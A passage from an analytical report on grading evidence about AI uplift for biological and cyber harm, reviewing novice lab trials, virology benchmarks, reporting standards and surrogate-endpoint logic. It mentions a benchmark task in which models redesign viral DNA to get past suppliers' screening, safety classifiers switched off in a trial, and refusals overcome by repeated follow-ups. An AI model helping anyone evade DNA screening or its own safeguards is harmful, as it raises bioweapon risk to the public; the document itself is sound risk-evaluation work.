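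A trial should measure an outcome as close to the harm as ethics allow. Answering questions about viruses is far from the harm, writing a workable plan is closer, and producing a harmless virus is closer still. Even Active Site's outcome left a lot out, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks, and had participants do each task separately instead of using the product of one in the next. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether a stand-in task predicts performance on similar tasks, for example by requiring it to explain more than a quarter of the variation in results. A task that only just passed would leave almost three quarters unexplained, so passing should be a minimum requirement.

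Finally, the trial needs enough participants. A trial's power is its chance of giving a significant result when the effect is real. Vaccaro and colleagues want at least 95%, because overlooking a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. They would size the trial to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety, and suggest a fivefold improvement as an example. That threshold seems too high for a catastrophic harm, because even doubling the number of novices who could make a pathogen would be alarming. Even a large trial can be less informative than its size suggests when nearly everyone fails in both groups, because the result then depends on the few people who succeed.

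### What the Active Site trial found

Only nine people completed the core sequence, the main outcome the researchers had registered in advance. They were four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The table gives each result with its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Outcome | Difference with AI, in percentage points | Risk ratio |
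|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (main outcome) | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Using a pipette | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

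The interval for the main outcome is so wide that AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The interval for the difference in percentage points is more informative. It seems doubtful that AI raises the success rate by at least ten points for these novices using these models over eight weeks, but the trial does not rule out that AI doubles the rate.

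The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance, with success rates of 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a lead at least this large about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. AI users also succeeded about six days earlier on average and with fewer attempts.

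This is the trial's best evidence of a real effect, but it isn't conclusive. Hong and colleagues tested each task separately and didn't adjust for the number of tests because they considered each task a distinct skill. This is reasonable when missing an effect is the greater danger. But with five independent tests at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about 23% of the time.

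Because so few people completed the harder tasks, the researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model allows for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between people, and uses results from the tasks with many successes to improve the estimates for those with few. For a typical task of this kind, it gives a risk ratio of about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and an 86% probability that AI helped at all. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low success rates, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered in advance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that there was probably no large effect but some signs of modest help. That seems fair if "large" means at least a tripling.

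AI users also got further with tasks they didn't finish. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress. However, the step results overlap, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already completed the first three. Some early steps also required little more than effort, such as starting the task or requesting any materials, even the wrong ones. In the cloning task, AI users made their first request sooner, but both groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. Still, someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in twenty, and the trial was too short to test this.

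The trial was also too small to reliably detect an effect at such low success rates. Based on pilot work, the researchers had expected 18.8% of people to complete the core sequence without AI and 40.4% to complete it with AI. With about 75 people per group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The researchers separately surveyed experts and skilled forecasters, whose predictions of 12% and 27% were also far too high. Given the actual success rate without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

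A panel should also note who paid for the trial. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members build AI models. It had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it. The advance registration helps because outsiders can check whether the main outcome in the paper is the one the researchers originally chose.

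### Biology problems at a computer

The other study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), was a collaboration between Scale AI, which provides data and testing to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It gave 57 novices problems from eight sets relevant to biosecurity, to be solved on a computer ("in silico"). The longest task took up to 13 hours. Some participants used several AI models, others had only the internet, and some alternated between the two.

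Zhang and colleagues' headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. This figure appears to be an odds ratio, because they describe its confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87) as one. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4, which is still a large effect. On a test of solving problems in virology experiments, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it. On a test about human pathogens, they scored 41% and 10%.

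Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. On the virology test, for instance, the experts scored 22%. But experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and novices had up to an hour and a half, so the comparison favors the novices.

AI models working alone often beat the people using them. On a test of molecular biology, the models scored 49% alone, while novices using them scored 25%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, where novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants weren't getting the most out of the models. About half of the AI users were unsure what to believe when they compared answers from different models, and a novice who can't tell which answer is right may well discard the right one.

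The study does worse than Active Site's on several of the checks. Ten people from non-technical backgrounds, such as English and film, answered questions in six of the eight sets. They alternated between having AI and having only the internet. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in ability, but a fixed alternation isn't random. Ten people are also too few to represent novices in general, however many questions they answer. The other 47 could program, and the researchers randomly assigned them to longer tasks, usually one per person. Only about 15 people worked on each of these tasks, so the groups were small.

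The researchers logged all use of their own platform but otherwise relied mainly on trust to keep the control group from using AI. Some participants had experience testing language models, unlike ordinary novices. A few found published test questions online, so the researchers stopped using one of the question sets early. Blinded scoring matters less here than in a laboratory because most of the questions had fixed answers.

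### Why the two studies differ

Differences in the AI models can't account for much of the gap, because both teams offered participants OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and let them use several models at once.

Chance could explain part of the difference between the results, since the Active Site trial was imprecise. But Zhang and colleagues' estimate of about 3.4 times is above 2.62, the upper end of Active Site's interval for a typical task. The weaknesses in the Scale AI and SecureBio study might have exaggerated the effect, but they are unlikely to have created it. Models that score 40% or more alone should help people who score 10% or less without them, even if those people only copy the answers.

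Hong and colleagues suggest that their participants did worse than the models' test scores would predict partly because novices aren't good at using AI. This is probably true, but it doesn't explain the gap between the two studies, because the novices in the other study also failed to get the most out of the models and still improved greatly.

Another possibility is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by practice and can't easily put into words. A text conversation is a poor way to teach someone to handle cells without contaminating them. Both groups at Active Site rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, also compares the two studies and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

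The results for the separate tasks don't fit the tacit knowledge explanation so well. AI seemed to help most with cell culture, which relies heavily on tacit knowledge. The AI group did slightly worse than the control group at cloning, which involves more planning on paper, such as choosing the right pieces of DNA. The participants' conversations with the models may explain this. Hong and colleagues found that the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for cloning. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed the conversations for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). They also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge wasn't the only barrier.

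The most convincing explanation is that AI could complete the computer tasks itself but could only advise on the laboratory ones. A person can finish a computer task by copying a correct answer into a form, but someone with correct instructions for growing cells still has to follow them for weeks, and one piece of bad advice can ruin the work. Zhang and colleagues' study offers some support for this. The only set of problems on which AI didn't help was a long virology task in which the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. With that information available to everyone, people without AI scored 58% and those with it scored 53%. The groups were small, though, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

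A team could test these explanations by giving the same novices and models both a written test and the matching laboratory task. If people with AI did much better on the written test but no better in the laboratory, the gap couldn't be due to the studies using different participants or models. Until someone does this, a panel should treat the two studies as evidence for separate claims, one about solving problems and the other about carrying out the laboratory work.

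### Earlier and later trials

The human studies before these two were mostly small. Hong and colleagues note that those from 2023 and 2024 mainly asked people to write plans or find information, and that the few involving laboratory work were short or had at most ten participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The researchers asked employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to get bacteria to produce a harmless marker molecule, using either an AI model or only the internet. A pilot like this is useful for finding out whether a trial is practical, but not for measuring the size of an effect.

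Some small trials have influenced important decisions. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's own trials found that AI gave novices notable help with acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for having too few participants, lacking control groups, and using methods too different to compare. Anthropic's decision may still have been sensible, because a small trial can justify a precaution without being strong evidence.

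Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that internal studies by the UK government's AI Security Institute found that novices can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks when they have access to AI. That would be uplift only if similar people without AI did worse. Transformer also reports what seems to be the study of virus-recovery plans that CSIS cites, but describes the result as a change in likelihood, not in odds. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, adds that AI-written instructions for experiments have proved feasible in a real laboratory. This finding is about the quality of the instructions and doesn't establish whether a novice could follow them.

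The institute also commissioned RAND to run a cybersecurity trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The researchers divided 157 people of different skill levels into groups with and without AI and gave them three simulated attacks to complete. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Most of AI's effects on completing a whole attack weren't statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants.

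The models' safeguards may have reduced these effects. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. The trial therefore partly measured the safeguards, and could understate what someone might do with a version that almost never refuses. Active Site turned off the safety classifiers, which is better suited to a hazard classification.

In Aguirre and colleagues' trial, AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. The researchers think it gave the novices some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Active Site's participants also seemed to get more help with starting tasks than with finishing them. Neither trial establishes this pattern alone, but it is more believable because it appeared in two very different fields. Future trials should therefore run long enough to show whether people who get a better start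 eventually finish.

All of these trials used models from 2025 or earlier. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models give more accurate advice on the kind of laboratory work Active Site tested, including the choice of DNA pieces that had caused trouble in the cloning task. If bad advice was one of the main obstacles in 2025, a new trial might well find a larger effect. But better advice doesn't necessarily make novices more successful, so a panel should wait for a trial before treating it as proof of uplift.

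### Grading the evidence from trials

IARC grades the evidence from studies of people before combining it with the other streams, and its main grades are "sufficient", "limited" and "inadequate". A panel on AI capabilities could use the same words for uplift trials, with definitions like these:

| Grade | What the panel needs to see |
|---|---|
| Sufficient | At least two well-run randomised trials by independent teams show an effect of the size in the claim. The participants, the AI and the outcome match the claim closely, and the panel can exclude luck, bias and secret use of AI with reasonable confidence. |
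| Limited | At least one trial makes a real effect believable, but an important doubt remains. The estimate may be imprecise, the outcome may be only an early step, or the researchers may not have assigned people at random. |
| Inadequate | Nobody has run a trial of the claim, or the trials are too small or too flawed to support a conclusion. |

For sufficient evidence, each trial's best estimate should reach the minimum uplift stated in the claim, and its confidence interval should exclude the possibility of no effect. Requiring the whole interval to lie above the minimum would prevent more false alarms, but very few teams could afford the larger trials this would need. The panel might also accept a single trial if it took place at several sites and found a very large effect, such as a rise in success rate from 2% to 40%.

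Requiring two trials of the same model would usually be impractical, because the developer would have replaced the model before the second team finished. The second trial could use a newer model instead. A positive result usually remains relevant, since newer models can do most of what older ones could. A finding of no effect goes out of date much faster, so Active Site's result from mid-2025 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

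A capability with "inadequate" evidence may still be harmful, as may an agent in IARC's Group 3. The grade covers a claim that nobody has tested, as well as a trial with ten participants that finds no significant difference. By these definitions, the two studies from February 2026 don't provide sufficient evidence that AI helps novices produce a virus. Active Site's estimates are too uncertain, and Zhang and colleagues' participants did no laboratory work.

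Some claims may never reach the top grade. To test whether AI helps experts design a new pathogen, researchers would need dozens of experts for months or years, and couldn't ethically let them finish the design. Even for harms this severe, a panel should keep its definitions and record the trial evidence as limited or inadequate. It should still recommend safeguards if the possible harm is bad enough, and look to the other evidence streams for more.

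## Judging proxy evaluations

Laboratory trials cost too much to repeat for every new model. In SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, the biosecurity researcher Jasper Götting estimates that a large enough uplift trial costs millions of dollars. Developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands, and running it on another model costs a fraction of that. Most of the evidence about dangerous capabilities therefore comes from proxy evaluations. Every proxy leaves something out, so a panel has to work out what a high score doesn't prove.

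### From quizzes to simulated work

Multiple-choice tests are usually the proxies that least resemble the harmful activity. Developers like them because a computer can mark them and the scores are easy to compare. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Some of these sets bear little resemblance to laboratory work. Ho and Berg thought many questions in one of them, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, were like a science quiz. In another, ProtocolQA, the model looks for an error that the test's writers inserted into a published laboratory protocol, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

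Open-ended questions are harder to guess because the model can't pick the right answer from a list. SecureBio's World Class Bio has 96 questions about biology that only a handful of specialists know, and graders check each answer for points it must include and points it must leave out. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, higher than any of the human experts, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The score is relevant to a claim about designing new pathogens, but someone copying a known virus may need little of this specialist knowledge.

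Experts can also question a model over many turns and follow up on whatever looks worrying. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, three biologists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours talking to two pre-release versions. In one conversation, the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a study that other scientists had done but not yet published. Conversations like this can reveal abilities that no fixed test covers. But they don't produce a score, and another expert might have asked different questions and formed a different impression.

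Agent tasks in simulated settings most closely resemble the harmful activity, because the model has to do part of the work. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes ABC-Bench, which has three such tasks. The model designs pieces of viral DNA that will join correctly, redesigns them to get past DNA suppliers' screening, and writes code for a robot that mixes the ingredients. Every model tested beat the median human expert on all three tasks.

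SecureBio also tried the robot task in a real laboratory, with an OpenAI model from 2025. A human assistant gave the model photographs and error messages, and all three attempts produced correctly assembled DNA. This is useful evidence that a simulated result can carry over to the real world, but it comes from only three attempts at one step.

The content of a proxy evaluation matters more than its format. A multiple-choice test about the step where novices usually fail may be better evidence than an elaborate simulation of a step that anyone can manage.

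### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known biological proxy is the Virology Capabilities Test, by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that 57 virologists helped develop its 322 questions. Many describe an experiment that has gone wrong, sometimes with a photograph, and the model has to work out why. The test covers methods that could serve both medicine and weapons, but leaves out overtly hazardous material. Its writers tried to avoid questions that anyone could answer by searching the internet.

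To get credit, the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Five statements allow 32 combinations, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time.

Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. A score that low could mean that the questions are very hard, or that some of the official answers are debatable. A panel should therefore ask how the question writers checked the official answers and how often other virologists agreed with those answers.

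Results published in April 2025 showed that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists tested, although it got more than half the questions wrong. AI Safety Newsletter's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* took the results to suggest that AI had surpassed experts in practical virology knowledge. That is a fair description if "knowledge" means answering questions about laboratory work. AI Frontiers' title goes further than the evidence, since the test didn't measure whether anyone had acquired a skill.

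Scores have risen since then. SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which outscored every virologist who had taken the test, and about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In July 2026, Anthropic reported 56% for Claude Mythos 5 and 59% for Claude Opus 5, and newer models may well score higher. The gaps between companies are too small to support firm conclusions, especially since the scores were calculated differently. SecureBio averaged at least ten runs of one version of GPT-5.5, while Anthropic reported the highest score among several versions of Opus 5. SecureBio's public dashboard is a better source for comparing models because its scores come from tests run with identical settings.

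### Why a high score can mislead

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the capability it is taken to measure. Written tests have doubtful construct validity for laboratory skill, just as passing a driving theory test doesn't show that someone can park. Ho and Berg conclude that a low score on the usual biological benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little danger, but that a high score is very ambiguous. They make a partial exception for the Virology Capabilities Test because it is very difficult and focuses on practical problems.

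The Active Site trial is a reason for caution even about that test. Its participants could use o3, but AI made no significant difference to how many completed the core laboratory tasks. Nobody could have predicted this result from the benchmark alone, though the trial was too imprecise to show that the benchmark is worthless.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 raise a similar doubt about ranking models. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on most of the company's automated biology tests, yet Anthropic judged it less capable of helping with novel weapons, partly because of an experiment that gave each model 24 hours to plan and design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, while an early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one attempt and none in another, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

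This suggests short, well-defined tasks can miss abilities that matter in a long project. But the experiment included only three attempts, and its result supported a lower classification for a product Anthropic was about to sell. A panel should want many more attempts before letting such an experiment outweigh the benchmarks.

To judge construct validity, a panel should ask for sample questions and a written explanation of how they relate to the step in the claim. It should also ask how people of known ability scored. If experienced virologists do no better than biology students, the test probably isn't measuring skill in virology.

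High scores can also come from memorised answers. To prevent this, test writers can keep questions private and mark their files with a "canary string", a unique piece of text that lets developers find the files and remove them from training data. Anthropic evaluated Opus 5 on two tests from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, based on unpublished genetic sequences. A panel should ask who has held the questions and whether anyone has tested the model on new ones. A model that scores 70% on published questions and 45% on new ones of equal difficulty has probably memorised some answers.

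Tests also become less useful as models improve. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish them. Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that most of the publicly described biological benchmarks were saturated, but that the Virology Capabilities Test was an exception. A threshold can stop being useful long before the test is saturated. Anthropic counts a score on the virology test as notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%. Claude Sonnet 5, the weakest of the four models in Anthropic's July comparison, scored 45%, so this threshold now barely helps distinguish new models from one another.

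Götting argues that saturation is manageable if testers run the old benchmark and its harder replacement on some of the same models to connect the two sets of scores. A panel should ask for those overlapping results. It should also ask how many questions have faulty reference answers, because a model that answered every question correctly would still score below 100%.

Comparisons with human experts are often unfair. A virologist with a failing experiment can think about it for a week and ask colleagues, but experts taking the test had only minutes for each question. Experts also often answer only some of the questions, which makes their individual scores unreliable. On World Class Bio, GPT-5.5 beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. Every ABC-Bench task involved writing code, and SecureBio found that the biologists fell behind most consistently on coding. The models'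 lead may therefore reflect skill in programming more than skill in biology.

Refusals make comparisons between models unfair. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on a SecureBio test about human pathogens, but it outscored GPT-5.5 because its score counted only the questions it answered. Those questions may have been easier than the ones it refused. Counting refusals as wrong answers would instead understate the knowledge of a model that refuses often.

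A panel should ask how testers chose the experts, how much time and what tools the experts had, and how the model did on the same questions each expert answered. It should also ask how testers counted refusals, how many attempts the model had, and whether its score is an average or the best result.

### The STREAM standard

Developers often leave these details out. Ho and Berg give an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, which set a threshold at five times the score people achieved with only the internet. That baseline was 25%, so the threshold would be 125%. This might make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but the report didn't give the range of possible scores.

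McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting benchmark results on chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Examples of what a developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The actor and type of misuse, the scores that would rule the capability in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
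| Test construction and marking | The number of questions, how the writers checked the answers, and how far markers agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, and how testers tried to get the best from it |
| Model performance | Typical scores, the uncertainty in them, and the number of runs |
| Baseline | Who the human test-takers were, how they scored, and how their test differed from the model's |
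| Interpretation | What would prove the conclusion wrong, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

Each criterion earns one point if the developer fully meets it, half a point if it meets a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. The information has to be in the model report. If a developer needs to keep something secret, it can show the details to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report.

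The criterion on thresholds is probably the most useful for a panel. In an example by McCaslin and colleagues, the testers register in advance that a score below 60%, the score science undergraduates achieve, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skill. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence that it has the skill, and would require further testing. If the testers chose the threshold after seeing the score, they could choose one that the model had missed.

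*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to developers' reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found that each report contained useful details missing from the others. All three were weak on sample questions and on how the testers had tried to get the best performance from the model. Developers could improve their reports a good deal just by copying each other's best practice.

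STREAM measures how well an evaluation is reported, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. A developer could get a full score by honestly reporting a useless test. A panel should therefore require good reporting before considering a result, and judge the test separately.

### How a proxy earns trust

Götting ranks the evidence on biological risk in four tiers. Theoretical arguments are at the bottom, followed by model evaluations, uplift studies in real laboratories, and actual attacks or near misses at the top. He leaves out demonstrations, such as a single alarming conversation, because he sees them as a way to communicate evidence from the other tiers. Even an attack might not be conclusive, since investigators would have to show that the attacker would have failed without AI.

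The ranking is useful as long as nobody applies it mechanically. Götting himself says that a weekend experiment with ten friends in a rented laboratory is hardly better than anecdote, so a careful benchmark can be more informative than a poor trial.

His most promising idea is to connect the second and third tiers through "correlates of uplift", test results that track how much a model helps people in a real trial. The name comes from vaccine research, where a "correlate of protection" is an easily measured sign, such as an antibody level, that predicts whether a vaccinated person will be protected. To find correlates of uplift, researchers would record how participants used AI during a trial and identify the advice that helped or misled them. They would then check whether a benchmark could detect the same strengths and mistakes, and whether models that scored higher on it also helped people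 more. If so, researchers could run a few trials and then rely on the cheaper benchmark for years.

Rodriguez and colleagues' study of the Active Site conversations is a start, but only a second trial could show whether newer models' better advice leads to more success.

Medicine has long experience with this problem. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure for strokes. It lets researchers test a drug without waiting years for people to fall ill. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed strict conditions for trusting one. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the real outcome, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. The surrogate must also capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. In symbols, with T for the outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment:

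P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

If a surrogate measurement is valid, then once we know a patient's result, knowing which treatment they received doesn't help us predict the outcome any better. For AI, the treatment is the model, the surrogate is its benchmark score, and the outcome is success in the laboratory. Two models with the same score should therefore help people equally in the laboratory.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, and ignoring it has led to deaths. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already been shown to suppress. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the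 743 on placebo. The drugs reduced the surrogate, extra beats, but could also cause fatal heart rhythms.

An AI benchmark could fail in the same way. Training might make a model better at exam questions and also more convincing when it is wrong, so its score rises while novices waste more time on bad advice. The benchmark could also fail more dangerously if a model became much more helpful in a way the benchmark didn't measure.

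### A hypothetical benchmark that stops working

Suppose researchers test four successive models on a laboratory troubleshooting benchmark. They also run a trial of each model with novices, 10% of whom succeed without AI. The numbers are invented, and the trials are large enough that chance matters little.

| Model | Benchmark score | Predicted success with AI | Actual success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
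| A | 30% | None made | 12% |
| B | 45% | None made | 18% |
| C | 60% | 24% | 19% |
| D | 62% | 25% | 40% |

From model A to model B, the benchmark score rises by 15 points and the success rate by 6, or 0.4 points of success per benchmark point. The gain makes sense because A often recommends the wrong materials and B rarely does. The researchers conclude that the benchmark score correlates with uplift.

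They use it to predict that C will raise success to 24%, but success in the trial reaches only 19%. C can answer harder questions about materials, but the novices already got good enough advice from B. Most of them now fail because they contaminate their cells, and C can't see what they are doing. D scores only two points higher than C on the benchmark, but it can watch through a camera and point out mistakes, and success rises to 40%. C and D have almost the same score and very different effects, so the benchmark clearly fails Prentice's last condition.

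A panel that relied on the benchmark would have overestimated C and badly underestimated D. It might not notice the overestimate, because with about 75 people using AI, as in the Active Site trial, an observed success rate of 19% would be compatible with a true rate from roughly 10% to 30%, which includes the prediction.

Researchers should recheck a correlate whenever models gain a new way of helping, such as live video or control of equipment. They should also record why participants fail, because a benchmark stops being useful once it no longer tests the step that holds people back.

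### Grading the evidence from proxies

IARC normally calls animal evidence sufficient if an agent causes cancer in at least two species, or in at least two independent studies of one species done at different times, in different laboratories or under different protocols. Replication guards against results that reflect something odd about one strain of mouse or one laboratory.

For AI, using a different kind of test is the closest equivalent of repeating an animal study in a different species, and using a different team is the equivalent of repeating it in a different laboratory. The second team should write its own questions or tasks, because if a benchmark's answers have leaked, every team that runs it could get the same inflated score.

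| Grade | What the panel needs to see |
|---|---|
| Sufficient | Independent teams have run at least two separately written tests, including an open-ended or agent test, and the model passed thresholds set in advance on both. The panel can exclude leaked answers and unfair comparisons with reasonable confidence. The tasks are almost the same as the outcome in the claim, or trials have shown that scores on such tests track that outcome. |
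| Limited | The model did well on at least one relevant and properly reported test, but an important doubt remains. One team may have produced all the results, or nobody may have compared the scores with real outcomes. |
| Inadequate | Nobody has run a relevant test, or the panel can't tell what the tests measured. Theoretical arguments and single demonstrations also belong here if there is nothing else. |

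The requirement about real outcomes is stricter than IARC's rule. IARC can call animal evidence sufficient without proof that the agent also causes cancer in people, and considers that question when it combines the streams of evidence. The stricter rule is justified because a tumour in a mouse is cancer, while answering a question about a virus correctly is not the same as doing laboratory work. Without this requirement, a model could get the top grade by passing two good exams, with no evidence about real outcomes.

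By these definitions, the evidence that current models can help novices produce a virus is limited. Models do very well on several relevant tests, and the robot experiment shows that one simulated step can work in reality, but no trial has yet shown that novices succeed more often with higher-scoring models. The top grade is easier to reach in cybersecurity, because breaking into a realistic copy of a company's network is almost the same task as breaking into the real one.

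## Judging mechanistic analysis

Mechanistic analysis looks for the reasons behind a result. A panel needs them to judge whether the result will hold for a different model, a different user or a real attack. In Active Site's study, for example, models that had outscored virologists on written tests made no significant difference to how many novices completed the core laboratory tasks. The test scores and success rates could not explain why. The novices' conversations with the models, which contained a lot of bad advice, partly explained it.

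For AI, "mechanistic analysis" can mean three things. In path analysis, researchers list the steps between an attacker and the harm and identify which of them AI makes easier. In model analysis, they examine a model's internal activity, its training data, and the effects of removing part of the model. In class inference, they draw conclusions about a model from a related one that someone has already classified. A panel should judge each separately, because even a perfect account of how an attack would unfold doesn't show that a particular model could help with it.

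### The path to harm

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps the steps from a hazard to a harm. For weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous capabilities, the event is the release of a dangerous agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The steps between the hazard and the event are the most useful for a panel. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a guide to designing uplift studies for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, recommends that researchers specify the whole chain before they begin. Its nuclear chain includes choosing a target, acquiring resources, crossing a border and protecting oneself.

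If an attacker has to complete every step, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, given success at the steps before it. These numbers are invented:

| Step | Without AI | With AI | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a workable plan | 50% | 90% | 1.8 times |
| Get the materials | 20% | 20% | None |
| Grow the virus | 5% | 10% | 2 times |
| Release it effectively | 20% | 24% | 1.2 times |
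| Complete all four | 0.1% | 0.43% | 4.3 times |

AI raises these novices' success rate by 40 percentage points at planning and only 5 at growing the virus, but the second improvement increases their overall chance of success slightly more. Half of them can already write a plan, so even perfect help with planning could only double their overall chance, while perfect help with growing the virus could multiply it by twenty. A panel should therefore pay most attention to evidence about the steps where most people fail.

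Path analysis can miss routes that the analyst didn't consider, such as an attacker stealing a virus instead of growing one. The probabilities assigned to each step are also usually guesses. A path based on observing where people get stuck, as researchers could do with Active Site's participants, deserves much more weight than one based only on expert judgment.

### What carcinogens have in common

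Cancer researchers can also imagine a harmful mechanism for almost any chemical. IARC found that its Working Groups had no widely accepted way to search for mechanistic evidence, so they covered different topics for different agents. Its rules now use a list of ten "key characteristics" that Smith and colleagues published in 2016, after looking at what established human carcinogens had in common. A carcinogen may:

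- react readily with DNA and proteins, either directly or after the body has processed it
- damage genes
- disrupt DNA repair or make the genome unstable
- change how genes are switched on and off
- cause oxidative stress, a build-up of reactive molecules that damage cells
- cause chronic inflammation
- suppress the immune system
- act on receptors, such as those for hormones
- make cells immortal
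- change how cells grow, die or get nutrients

Some carcinogens have only one main characteristic. Ethylene oxide, for example, damages genes, and the dioxin TCDD acts on a receptor. Because these characteristics are observable, experts can agree that an agent has one without agreeing on every step from exposure to tumour.

IARC gives the most weight to mechanistic evidence from people exposed to the agent, then to evidence from human cells or tissues, and then to evidence from other experimental systems. An AI panel could similarly give the most weight to records of people using the model, then to experiments on the model, and then to experiments on smaller research models. Most of the clearest experiments on AI models have used small ones, so they would get the least weight under this ranking.

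A list of key characteristics would be harder to compile for AI than for carcinogens. Smith and colleagues could draw on around a hundred established carcinogens, but there is no comparable collection of models that have demonstrably helped people cause a catastrophe. Candidates might include the ability to notice one's own mistakes, work from photographs and stick to a plan for days, but without such a collection they would be educated guesses.

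### Are the characteristics too common?

Critics in the chemical industry object that many harmless substances share these characteristics. In 2017, Richard Becker of the American Chemistry Council, an industry association, and his colleagues tested how well the characteristics predict cancer. They used automated laboratory tests that IARC had matched to seven of the ten characteristics, and tried to predict which chemicals the US Environmental Protection Agency considered potential carcinogens. Their predictions were no better than chance.

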